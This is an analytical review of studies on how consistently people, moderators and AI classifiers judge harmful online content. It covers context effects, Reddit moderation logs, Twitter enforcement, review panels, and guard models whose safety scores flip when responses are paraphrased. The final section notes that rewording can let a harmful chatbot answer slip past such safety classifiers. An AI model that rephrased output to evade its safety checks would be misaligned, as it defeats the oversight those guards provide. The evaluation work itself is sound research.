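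Swearing explains much of the drop. In one exchange, a user jokes about making an angry phone call, and another plays along by swearing and pretending to hang up. Without the first tweet, the reply looks aggressive rather than friendly. Across all the tweets, the correlation between containing a swear word and being labelled abusive fell from 0.77 without context to 0.39 with it.

Menini and colleagues also point out that people found fewer abusive tweets when the thread was longer. That is partly because tweets from long threads looked less abusive even on their own:

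| Earlier tweets in the thread | Abusive when shown alone | Abusive when shown in the thread | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 11.6% | 42% |
| 2 to 5 | 18.1% | 9.7% | 47% |
| 6 or more | 14.1% | 6.2% | 56% |

The relative fall does grow with the length of the thread, but much less steeply than the raw percentages suggest.

The Wikipedia and Twitter results look more alike after allowing for how rare toxic comments were on Wikipedia, although *Graphically Speaking* (2025), a paper on detecting abuse in conversations, presents them as contrasting. When raters saw the context, four of the 11 toxic labels on Wikipedia disappeared (36%), and nine of the 239 non-toxic labels became toxic (4%). On Twitter, at least 46% of the abusive labels disappeared. Wikipedia still gained more toxic labels than it lost because it had so many more non-toxic comments. Random noise would also make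 rare labels disappear often, so the similarity doesn't prove that context worked the same way in both.

### Replies that attack hate

A harsh reply may be hate speech or an attack on someone else's hate speech, and the words alone often don't show which. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) used hate words to find 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments and replies. Separate groups of crowd workers labelled each reply "hate", "counter-hate" or "neutral", one group seeing only the reply and the other also seeing the comment it answered.

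| Label with the first comment shown | Labelled hate without it | Counter-hate without it | Neutral without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counter-hate | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

People who could not see the first comment recognised only about a quarter of the counter-hate and called nearly a fifth of it hate. For example, "You're a sick person" looks like an attack if the reader doesn't know what the other user had just written.

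With the first comment shown, raters labeled 28% of replies hate, 23% counter-hate and 49% neutral. Yu and colleagues' figures imply that about 38% of labels changed overall, though they write that judgments change for most comments. For a moderator who only has to decide whether a reply is hate, about 21% of verdicts changed. About 12% of replies became hate when the first comment appeared, and 9% stopped being hate. Different people rated the replies with and without the first comment, so ordinary disagreement between raters accounts for some of these changes.

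### Does context help people agree?

A change in labels doesn't show which labels are better. In *Quantifying the impact of context*, Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022) tried to measure label quality through agreement between annotators. Ten trained students labelled 10,759 YouTube comments about COVID-19 as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. In the first round, they read whole discussions under each video. Two weeks later, they labelled the comments one at a time, in random order. Two students labelled each comment in each round, and no student saw the same comment twice.

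The typical annotator agreed with the others at an alpha of 0.617 with context and 0.582 without. Eight of the ten annotators agreed with the others more when they had context. The gap was larger for replies (0.600 with context and 0.548 without) than for comments that started a discussion (0.617 and 0.607), as one would expect if replies depend more on what came before.

Context also made the students slightly stricter. They labelled 71.6% of comments acceptable with context and 74.1% without it. The difference was most striking for violent comments. In 62 pairs of labels, the annotator with context chose "violent" and the one without chose "acceptable", while the reverse happened in 23. For example, both annotators who saw "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress called it violent, while both who saw it alone called it acceptable.

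Some of the higher agreement with context may come from a shared bias rather than better understanding. With context, two annotators read the same discussion in much the same order, so a run of vicious comments could have shifted both their thresholds in the same direction. Without context, the order was random. The gap for replies is some evidence against this explanation, because a shared order should have raised agreement on the opening comments too.

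### Why some collections depend on context more than others

The experiments differ greatly in how many verdicts they changed, and half of them can only give a minimum:

| Experiment | Material | Verdicts that changed | Net direction with context | Same people judged both versions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ljubešić and colleagues | YouTube comments and replies | At least 2.5% | More harmful | Same ten people, never the same comment |
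| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Random Wikipedia comments | 5.2% | More harmful | No |
| Xenos and colleagues | Random news comments | 5.3% | Less harmful | Almost certainly not |
| Menini and colleagues | Tweets in threads | At least 8.4% | Less harmful | Same pool of workers |
| Sap and colleagues | Tweets in African American English | At least 12% | Less harmful | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Reddit pairs found with hate words | About 21% | Slightly more harmful | No |

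(Ljubešić and colleagues describe the news experiment as finding more toxicity with context, but its own figures show less.)

Context rarely changes the verdict on randomly sampled comments because most of them are far from the threshold. A polite remark about a train timetable is harmless whatever it replies to. A sample collected by searching for hate words contains many comments whose verdict depends on whether the writer was using a word, quoting it or objecting to it. In-group speech is a more extreme case because the speaker's identity decides the verdict.

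A comment's wording can indicate whether raters need context to judge it. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the comment alone, how much context would shift raters' judgments. Of 250 new comments picked using the model, 39.6% were context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of 250 random ones. A comment counted as sensitive if ratings with and without context differed by more than the two panels' combined standard errors. Noise alone will sometimes produce such a gap, but it would not explain so large a difference between the two sets of comments. Reading earlier messages takes time, so a platform could use such a model to decide when a moderator should do it.

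None of these experiments had the same person judge the same comment with context, without it, and then again with nothing changed. The shares in the table therefore combine the effect of context with raters' ordinary inconsistency and, in most cases, with differences between raters. The net shifts are better evidence than the totals because noise largely cancels out in them.

### Carry-over from the previous item

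A moderator's verdict on an item can be influenced by the item before it in the queue, even though the two are usually unrelated. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for correlations between successive labels in three crowdsourced datasets. They found that some annotators' labels shifted towards the one they had just given, while others' shifted away from it.

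For harm, the nearest measurement is Eckman and colleagues' experiment, in which people called the same tweets hate speech much more often after milder tweets than after worse ones. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* similarly reported feeling more alert to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row, and giving the next texts lower scores. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that annotators sometimes notice the effect and still can't prevent it.

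The Estonian annotators each read the texts in a different random order, so if earlier texts influenced how they judged later ones, that would have added to their disagreement. With a shared order, the same influence could have shifted everyone's ratings in the same direction and gone unnoticed, as may have happened with the YouTube discussions.

Carry-over is much harder to detect in a conversation, because successive messages are related. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) examined labels for successive turns in conversations with language models and found a typical correlation of 0.35 between one turn's "malicious" label and the next. If a fifth of turns were labelled malicious, a turn would get that label 48% of the time after a malicious turn and 13% of the time after a harmless one. These labels may be accurate, since a user with bad intentions will often stay malicious for several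 turns. But the turns were labelled in batches of 30, and each new batch came with the labels for the previous five turns, which may have encouraged repetition. The analysis could not separate the effect of persistent users from the effect of seeing earlier labels.

The comment above a reply may show raters what the reply means, but it may also make the reply look gentle or harsh by comparison. A researcher could separate these effects by showing raters some replies under the real comment and others under an unrelated comment of equal toxicity. Any shift in ratings under the unrelated comment would be a contrast effect, and any further shift under the real one would be a reasonable response to what the comment shows about the reply's meaning.

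### Models given the same context

Earlier classifiers gained little from context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that it helped theirs, probably because so few comments depended on it. *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (Pérez, Luque and colleagues, 2022) found a larger gain on 56,869 Twitter replies to Argentine news outlets. Adding the outlet's post raised the classifier's F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 65.5 to 69.7. Adding the full article as well lowered it to 68.1.

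The gains were largest where the headline identifies the target. For hatred of criminals, F1 rose from 52.9 to 69.9, and for hatred of LGBTI people from 36.6 to 48.2. Readers can recognize the hostility in a comment such as "go break some legs boy" only if they know that the footballer in the headline is a trans woman. The experiment doesn't measure how context changes human verdicts, because the six annotators always saw the article. As Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, their classifier without context therefore had to predict labels from people who had information it wasn't given.

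Newer language models can easily read the earlier comment, but they may not use it as people do. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared seven models with human raters on comments from the archive of news sites that Xenos and colleagues used. The models tended to mistake direct address for toxicity. Among comments that people considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

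Replies deep in a thread use "you" more often, so Haiku's labels showed conversations becoming more toxic as they go on. Haiku's toxicity rate rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the human rate fell by 0.12 points. When Haiku was shown the previous comment, the gap between the two trends among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. Some of that increase could be a fair response to context, since the human raters had not seen the previous comment, but the gap was already large when Haiku hadn't seen it either.

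People and models also differed on replies to toxic comments. Raters who saw only the reply labelled it toxic 2.48 times as often when it answered a toxic comment as when it answered a non-toxic one. For raters who saw both comments, the figure was 3.36. For all seven models, however, the link between a toxic comment and a toxic label on the reply was weaker when they could see the earlier comment. People may read hostility into a reply to a hostile comment, as with the sarcastic "Great argument!", while models may rate the reply as mild by comparison.

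Some of the human increase may instead come from less noisy labels, since the raters who saw both comments were a different, carefully screened panel. Yue and Vance show that noisy labels weaken the measured link. Their figure falls from 2.39 when each label uses all of a comment's raters to 1.63 when it uses only one. The change of panel can't explain why the models moved in the opposite direction, because each model was compared with itself. Random variation is also a poor explanation, at least for Haiku, because repeating the labelling in a later batch changed only 2.4% of its verdicts.

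## Moderators at work: reversals on Reddit and repeated panels

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who labelled content for researchers, but Reddit's logs record each time a working moderator approves or removes something. Reddit consists of thousands of discussion communities called subreddits, where volunteer moderators enforce the community's own rules. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined five years of logs from 24 subreddits, with about 4.3 million approvals and removals of 3.7 million comments, and looked for cases where one moderator overturned another.

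These communities had all chosen to publish their logs, and most, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, dealt with politics or other contentious subjects. The researchers included only subreddits with at least 250 disputes that ended in approval and 250 that ended in removal, which excluded quiet communities. People took 56% of the actions, and bots took the other 44%. The researchers left out everything after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, in case language models had changed how people moderated.

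### How often moderators overturn one another

A comment counted as disputed if at least two moderators had acted on it and their actions included both an approval and a removal. In one example, a bot removed a comment because of a word on its list, a person restored it, and another person removed it again.

Disputed comments accounted for 578,000 actions, or 13.5% of all actions. Alipour and colleagues describe this as one case in seven, but a dispute takes at least two actions, so the share of comments must be smaller. Those actions can cover at most 289,000 comments, or just under 8% of the total.

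It is unclear how many of these disputes were between people. By one of the paper's counts, 46% involved a bot, which leaves 54% among people only. By another, 87% began with a bot's action and ended with a person's, and only 8% began and ended with a person's. For both counts to be right, disputes among people would have to average about 28 actions each, far more than the rest, which is hard to believe. People overturned one another on at most about 4% of comments if the first count is right, and on at most 0.6% if the second is.

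When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time, while people who acted first approved the comment 69% of the time. Many of the bots' removals came from crude keyword filters. One bot removed a comment containing the word "europoor" as racist, and another removed one containing "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched a ban on transgender topics. A person who restores such a comment is correcting a filter, so the reversal is weak evidence of how consistently people judge harm.

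The disputes also do not show how often bots are wrong, because a bad removal that nobody checks counts as undisputed. On some political subreddits, bots removed comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot", and human moderators rarely restored them.

### Which rules they disagreed about

Moderators gave a usable reason for about 594,000 of the comments. Alipour and colleagues grouped these reasons by rule, after excluding comments that moderators handled only because they were reviewing the whole discussion. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases and 5% of the undisputed ones. Hate speech (9% of disputed cases), brigading (8%) and harassment (7%) were also more common among disputes. In brigading, users of one subreddit go to another as a group to disrupt or steer its discussions. Formatting rules made up almost 11% of the undisputed cases and caused few disputes.

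Much of the pattern probably arises because a moderator has to guess at a writer's intentions to decide whether a comment is trolling, while anyone can check whether a title is too long. Keyword filters also explain some of it, because a filter that looks for slurs will produce many mistaken removals labelled "hate speech" for people to reverse.

### The 51-day gap in experience

Across 11,587 pairs of opposing actions, the person who reversed a decision had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer than the person who made it (95% confidence interval 37 to 65 days). Alipour and colleagues interpret this as a "hierarchy of competence" in which experts correct less experienced colleagues.

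The gap is too small to support that description. If the pairs are treated as independent, the width of the confidence interval implies that differences in experience had a standard deviation of about 770 days. If those differences were also normally distributed, the more experienced moderator would have made the reversal in about 53% of pairs. Some of the 51 days may also be the delay between the two actions, because the researchers measured each moderator's experience on the day that moderator acted. Even a large gap would not show that the senior moderator was right, since new moderators may hesitate to overrule senior ones.

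### Language models on disputed cases

Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models 24,000 of the comments, along with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove each one. They counted the last action in the log as the correct answer. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. A perfect score is 1, and coin tosses would score about 0.5 if both outcomes were equally common.

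| Model | Undisputed, people only | Disputed, bot involved | Disputed, people only | Undisputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The models were poor at predicting even undisputed decisions by people. They did slightly worse when a person had disagreed with a bot and much worse when people had disagreed with one another. They did just as badly when a bot was involved and nobody objected, perhaps because keyword filters and bulk removals often have little to do with whether a comment breaks a rule.

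The researchers also measured how much a comment's text reveals about its fate. They trained a classifier to predict the outcome and calculated

information in the text = log₂ P(outcome given the text) − log₂ P(outcome)

Approvals and removals were equally common in this sample, so the second probability is one half and the highest possible score is 1. A negative score means that the text made the moderators' actual decision look less likely. Moderators removed the comment "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment", which scored −2.9. The classifier had put the chance of removal at only about 7%, and the text gives no obvious reason to expect it.

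The models scored lower on decisions that people disputed among themselves than on undisputed ones. Alipour and colleagues conclude that such cases are intrinsically difficult and that more capable models may not help. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the outcome is hard to predict from the comment and the rules. The models did not see the conversation or the user's history, which a moderator can look up. When two reasonable moderators disagree, the outcome also depends partly on who acts last, which nobody could predict from the comment. Nobody gave the same limited information to a human moderator from another community, so the low scores can't show that people would do better.

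A further analysis compared Llama 70B's answers with each human moderator's action in the disputed cases. The model matched about 53% of actions at baseline. A figure near half is expected, because when two moderators take opposite actions, the model matches exactly one of them. Agreement rose to about 65% when the text was two standard deviations clearer, but only to about 56% when the moderator was two standard deviations more experienced.

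### Decisions that nobody looks at twice

The logs contain about 4.3 million actions on 3.7 million comments, so at least roughly 85% of the comments had only one action. A moderator who checks a colleague's decision and agrees with it has no reason to act, so the logs don't show how many decisions a second moderator checked. The rate of disputes is therefore a poor guide to how often moderators would disagree if they all judged the same comments.

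Moderators also have reasons to leave a decision alone when they disagree with it. For *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight Reddit moderators, most of whom thought disagreements were rare in their teams. But one said moderators hardly ever find out what their colleagues have decided. Another team tried to back up its moderators' decisions "even if it's something we might disagree with".

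Koshy and colleagues know of only two studies that directly measured how often moderators disagree. Both had moderators review comments from their own large discussion subreddits. In a 2019 study by Lucas and colleagues, two moderators disagreed on 23% of comments (kappa = 0.46). The other study was part of *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023). *Venire* gives its disagreement rate as 13% in one place and 16% in another. Even 13% is several times the rate at which people overturned one another in the logs. The comparison is rough, because the r/ChangeMyView study used comments that users had reported, which are probably harder to judge than the average comment in a log.

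Moderators in the two studies also disagreed with the original decision on a comment 26% to 28% of the time. They disagreed with one another less often, although the original decision was made under the same community's rules. That decision may have rested on context that the studies left out, or the rules may have changed since.

None of these figures measures whether a moderator is consistent with themselves. Alipour and colleagues count a dispute only when it involves two different moderators, so a comment that one person removed and later restored counts as undisputed. Including these reversals wouldn't make a fair retest either, because the moderator would often remember the comment and have a reason to look again, such as an appeal. Researchers could instead search the logs for identical comments posted weeks apart and check whether the same moderator treated them alike.

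### Hateful tweets that stayed up

Commercial platforms reveal less about their decisions than these subreddits do, so Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) audited Twitter from outside in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They sampled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company, and had three trained native speakers judge each one against Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. Five months later, they checked which tweets were still online.

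About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6% of them, and users may have deleted some of the other missing tweets themselves. Hateful tweets were at most slightly more likely to disappear than harmless ones. After adjusting for other differences between tweets, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely.

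A user who compared two randomly chosen hateful tweets would have found one online and the other gone about 32% of the time (2 × 0.204 × 0.796). To that user, the platform would look as inconsistent as an annotator who contradicts a third of their own labels. Borderline judgments can't explain much of this inconsistency, because tweets that annotators confidently called hateful were no more likely to disappear than those they were unsure about, nor was violent hate more likely to disappear than other hate. Because hateful tweets are rare, the study could have missed modest differences between these groups.

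A shortage of reviewers is a better explanation. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which AI ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they are getting, and people review those at the top. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this system would have prevented only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Most hateful tweets probably stayed up because nobody reviewed them, and making individual moderators more consistent would have made little difference.

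### Reviewers who can see earlier votes

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes but is less likely to do so after seeing the first verdict. On the technology news site Slashdot, moderators who reviewed other moderators' decisions called 92% of them fair, according to *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*. Agreement was lower, at 77% to 87%, between Reddit moderators who judged comments separately. The sites and tasks differ, but moderators can also call a colleague's decision fair even if they would have decided differently themselves.

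In *Beyond Accuracy*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Rottier (2025) tested the effect of visible votes on a much more serious task. Police forces and child protection organisations keep databases of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of known child sexual abuse images and terrorist material. Platforms use these databases to block matching files automatically, so a wrong entry can block a legal image on many sites, and a missing one can let an illegal image circulate.

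Two raters from the Dutch National Police classified 2,031 real items of potentially illegal material. They agreed 89.4% of the time when they voted independently and 97.1% of the time when they could see earlier votes. Disagreement was almost three quarters lower when votes were visible, at 2.9% compared with 10.6%. Agreement also depended on voting order, which suggests that earlier votes influenced later ones.

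Some of that influence may have been useful. In a later discussion, the raters said they often reclassified an image as illegal once they recognised it as part of a known series, and a colleague's vote could prompt someone to look for that connection. But they also disagreed about the ages of people in the images, and in those cases later raters may simply have followed the first vote. An organisation that reported only the 97.1% would make its reviewers look much more reliable than they are.

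Some organisations use triple verification, in which three reviewers must independently confirm that an image is illegal before it enters the database. Suppose each reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. All three would wrongly confirm only one legal image in 8,000, compared with one in 20 for a single reviewer. But they would all confirm only 86% of illegal images, so 14% would stay out of the database, compared with 5% for a single reviewer. If reviewers follow one another's votes, both differences shrink and the extra reviews add little.

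Triple verification also exposes three people to each image instead of one. The experts Rottier interviewed valued the protection against false positives but questioned whether it was worth the emotional toll, given the volume of material. Rottier recommends fewer checks for clear cases and more for ambiguous ones.

### Reconvening the same jury

Reviewers can also discuss a case before they decide. Testing whether this makes their decisions more repeatable is hard, because a group that meets again will remember its earlier decision. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, solved this by changing the pseudonyms participants in an online jury saw for one another. The same people could then deliberate on a similar case without realising they had worked together before.

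Juries were about as consistent as individuals, although the researchers had expected early remarks to send the same jury in different directions on similar cases. According to the legal news site JD Supra, 1,403 people took part in 259 online trials, and groups that deliberated were consistent about 63% of the time. When the researchers combined the votes of people who had not deliberated together, the verdicts were consistent only about 46% of the time.

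These figures are not comparable to the retests of annotators, because the second case was only similar to the first and some changes of verdict may have been reasonable. The margin of error for the 63% is about six points if each of the 259 trials supplied a separate comparison, and larger if not.

Voting made verdicts less consistent in this experiment, although the majority vote of the 22 bilingual annotators was more consistent than most of its members. The difference may lie in how evenly opinion was split. If people are equally divided on a case and each repeats their own verdict 63% of the time, a majority vote of five of them would be repeated only about 59% of the time, because one or two changes of mind are often enough to change the result. Voting makes verdicts more consistent when most people lean the same way. The reported 46% is lower than an even split would produce, so chance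 or some feature of the experiment must also have played a part.

Discussion seems to have made juries more consistent partly by strengthening whichever opinion the majority held at the start. When a jury starts out split three to two and ends up unanimous, one person's change of mind is less likely to reverse the verdict. But this consistency doesn't show that the initial majority was right, and a platform that recorded only the unanimous verdict would lose the information that the case had been close.

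### Sending only some cases to a panel

Most volunteer teams do not have time for several moderators to review every comment. Koshy and colleagues built Venire to pick out the comments where a panel would make the most difference. It uses a language model trained on past decisions to predict how each member of the team would judge a new comment. The tool suggests a panel vote if the team seems likely to disagree, or if most of its members seem likely to reject the decision that a moderator has just made.

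The researchers first simulated this on 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each of which five people had rated for toxicity. They used one person's rating as the initial decision. If the comment went to a panel, they added a second person's rating, and a third if the first two differed. They checked how often the final decision matched the majority of the five ratings. Sending just over 30% of comments to a panel worked about as well as sending all of them.

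The best method was to pick comments where the first decision differed from the predicted majority. Picking those where the model expected the closest split hardly improved the match with the majority, which makes sense because a small panel helps less with the most contested comments than with those that have a lone dissenter. If five people split four to one, a single rater matches the majority 80% of the time, and a panel of three always does. If they split three to two, a single rater matches it 60% of the time and a panel only 70%.

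For a more realistic test, Koshy and colleagues recruited 34 crowd workers to apply r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness and hostility towards other users. The workers read condensed guidelines and practised on examples. About 60% of comments had to go to a panel to come close to the results of sending them all. That works out at 1.6 to 2.2 reviews per comment, a useful but modest saving on the 2 to 3 needed when every comment goes to a panel.

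Part of the difference probably comes from the training data. To imitate a real moderation log, the researchers gave the model only 3,280 comments with one decision each, so it rarely had direct evidence of two people disagreeing. The comments were also more contentious. The paper's accuracy figures imply that fewer than five out of six raters agreed on about 39% of them.

People also found these disagreements hard to predict. The model and the crowd workers were both right about 62% of the time when they predicted whether six other raters would largely agree. Someone who always predicted agreement would have been right about 61% of the time. The model could still rank comments by their likelihood of disagreement somewhat better than chance. The crowd workers' low accuracy is a reason to be cautious about relying on moderators to know which of their own decisions are contentious. Two of the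 moderators interviewed also worried that their colleagues might lack the self-awareness to ask for a panel.

Consistency here means matching the majority of the raters, so the simulations show that panels make a decision depend less on which moderator picks up the case. They don't show whether the same panel would decide the same way a month later. The researchers also didn't test Venire in a live community, where panels would cause delays. One moderator pointed out that if an answer takes three days, the discussion is over and the decision hardly matters.

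Six moderators then tried Venire on real comments from r/ChangeMyView while thinking aloud. Most said the predictions affected whether they started a panel, but not whether they wanted to remove the comment. But one said that when they were unsure about a case and the model's prediction seemed certain, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts". If many moderators did the same, their decisions would become more uniform without their own judgment becoming steadier, and the next version of the model would be trained on those decisions. Venire already hides colleagues' votes until a moderator has voted, and hiding the model's predictions until then would reduce this risk.

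## Guard models tested on paraphrases

In experiments on people, researchers have softened comments, translated them and reframed moral dilemmas, but have hardly ever paraphrased a message neutrally. Guard models are easier to test this way, because a computer can write and score thousands of paraphrases. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six openly available guards: a smaller and a larger version each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each guard reads a chatbot's response and gives it a safety score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the threshold. In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, although both are refusals.

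A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, prepared the material. It answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about subtle hate speech, reworded each answer several times, and discarded any rewording that it judged to have a different meaning. Each guard then scored the original answers and the remaining paraphrases. The researchers reported label flip rates, which count a response if any paraphrase changes its label, separately for originals that the guard had scored as confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 to 1):

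| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The threshold model predicts frequent flips among ambiguous responses. The flip rates for confidently unsafe responses are more worrying, because a harmful answer could get through if the chatbot phrased it differently.

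### How many responses each band held

Pinneri and Louizos do not report how many responses were in each band, but several bands probably held a few dozen at most. A rate of 35.71% is 5 in 14, 38.9% is 7 in 18, and 76.92% is 10 in 13, and rates based on hundreds of responses would seldom all match such simple fractions. If Granite Guardian 2B had only 14 confidently unsafe responses, the 95% confidence interval for its rate would be about 16% to 61%.

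The safe band contained many more responses. Granite Guardian 8B's flip rate of 0.06% is possible only with at least 1,539 responses, because one flip among fewer would round to a higher figure. The overall flip rates must therefore be far lower than most of the rates in the table. Llama Guard 8B flipped on 59.1% of the responses it scored below 0.5 and on 0.54% of the rest. If 2% of all responses scored below 0.5, it flipped on only 1.7% overall.

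Some responses may also have landed in the unsafe band because their wording happened to score unusually low. Their paraphrases would then tend to score higher, just as people's most extreme ratings tend to be milder when they rate the same content again. The guard is still inconsistent in these cases, but it may have misclassified the original rather than the paraphrases.

The flip rates also rise with the number of paraphrases per response. With ten independent paraphrases, a flip rate of 50% would mean that only about 7% of them changed the verdict.

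### Equal meaning and equal harm

No person rated whether Qwen's paraphrases were as harmful as the originals. Qwen checked only whether the meaning was the same. Pinneri and Louizos tested this check on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs that Qwen accepted as equivalent, people had rated 64% as very similar.

That figure probably makes the filter look worse than it was, because only a quarter of the test pairs were very similar. If four in five of Qwen's own paraphrases were faithful and the filter made errors at the same rates, about 96% of the paraphrases it kept would be faithful.

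But a faithful paraphrase can still be more or less harmful than the original. In one of the paper's pairs, Llama Guard 8B gave "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" a score of 0.50 and "They should go back to their own country" a score of 0.02. The second is a familiar taunt against immigrants, and a moderator enforcing a rule against contempt could reasonably delete it and keep the first. Another pair is about shutting people with mental disabilities away from society. The score rose from 0.26 to 0.87 when the paraphrase presented this as "for their own protection". This change is harder to defend, because the proposal is much the same in kinder words.

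Refusals are a cleaner test, since declining to answer is harmless in almost any tone. The researchers wrote a set of refusals by hand, checked that they were equivalent, and paired them with many prompts. Llama Guard 8B gave each refusal an average score of about 0.96 or higher across the prompts. But on at least one prompt, its score for "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" differed by 0.96 from its score for a standard refusal. So the guard makes some mistakes that a difference in tone can't justify, though they seem to be rare.

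### Training a guard to agree with itself

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give every version of a response the same score. This needs no human labels. For each set of paraphrases, the method calculates one target from the guard's own scores. It then adjusts a small number of added weights to reduce the average distance from that target:

loss = (|p₁ − target| + … + |pₙ − target|) / n

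Here p₁ to pₙ are the scores of the n versions.

The choice of training target can change the verdict a guard learns. Suppose a guard gives five versions of a response safety scores of 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.53, so training towards the mean would teach the guard to classify all five as safe, although it had classified three as unsafe. Training towards the median, 0.40, would teach it to classify all five as unsafe, in line with most of its original classifications.

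Training towards the mean produced the fewest flips among ambiguous responses, but apparently by pushing scores upwards, towards safe. Some guards no longer scored any response as confidently unsafe. A guard that labels everything safe would never flip, but it would also miss every unsafe response. The median is less sensitive to a few high scores, but it still follows the majority, and most paraphrases in this collection scored as safe. On BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, average accuracy fell by 0.7% to 1.3% of its starting value with the mean and by 0.6% to 1.5% with the median.

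The researchers' own "skew-aware" target depends on how the scores are spread. It first converts each score p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out the scale near 0 and 1. It then calculates

skew = (Q1 + Q3 − 2 × median) / (Q3 − Q1)

where Q1 and Q3 are the 25th and 75th percentiles. If a few scores lie far above the rest, the skew is positive and the target is the 25th percentile. If a few lie far below, the skew is negative and the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the target is the 40th percentile. In the example, the skew is about 0.6, so the target is 0.30 and the guard learns to call all five versions unsafe.

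With this target, average accuracy rose by 2.4% to 2.8% relative to its starting value. Part of the gain may come from the guards becoming stricter rather than more consistent. A target at the 40th percentile lowers scores slightly even when they are evenly spread, which helps a guard that was too lenient. A comparison with guards whose only change was a cutoff moved from 0.5 would show how much the paraphrases contributed.

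The rule also isn't always cautious. If the guard scores most versions of a harmful response as safe and a few as unsafe, the target moves toward safe and the guard unlearns its correct answers. The training uses no outside information about which scores are right.

### More consistent on unsafe responses, less on safe ones

After training, Llama Guard 8B's average flip rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and its accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. Granite Guardian 8B's flip rate fell from 27.9% to 9.1%, and its accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.9%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the flip rates Pinneri and Louizos report for the trained guards' separate bands average 27.8% and 5.3%, rather than 24.7% and 9.1%.

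These averages are also misleading because they give a band with perhaps a few dozen responses the same weight as one with more than a thousand. They can also fall when no verdict changes. The researchers also tried temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds score by a constant and so can move scores closer to 0.5 but never across it. ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate dropped from 29.8% to 1.1% because the scaling had moved responses from one band to another.

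Dividing the responses at 0.5 avoids this problem. The table shows each guard before and after training:

| Guard model | Flips among responses labelled unsafe | Flips among responses labelled safe | Accuracy on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7% → 65.3% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
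| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

After training, all six guards became more consistent on responses they labelled unsafe, but five became less consistent on responses they labelled safe. Since safe labels were far more common, the total number of flips may well have increased. If 2% of responses were labelled unsafe both before and after training, Llama Guard 8B's overall flip rate would have risen from 1.7% to 2.6%. It would have fallen only if that share was above about 10%.

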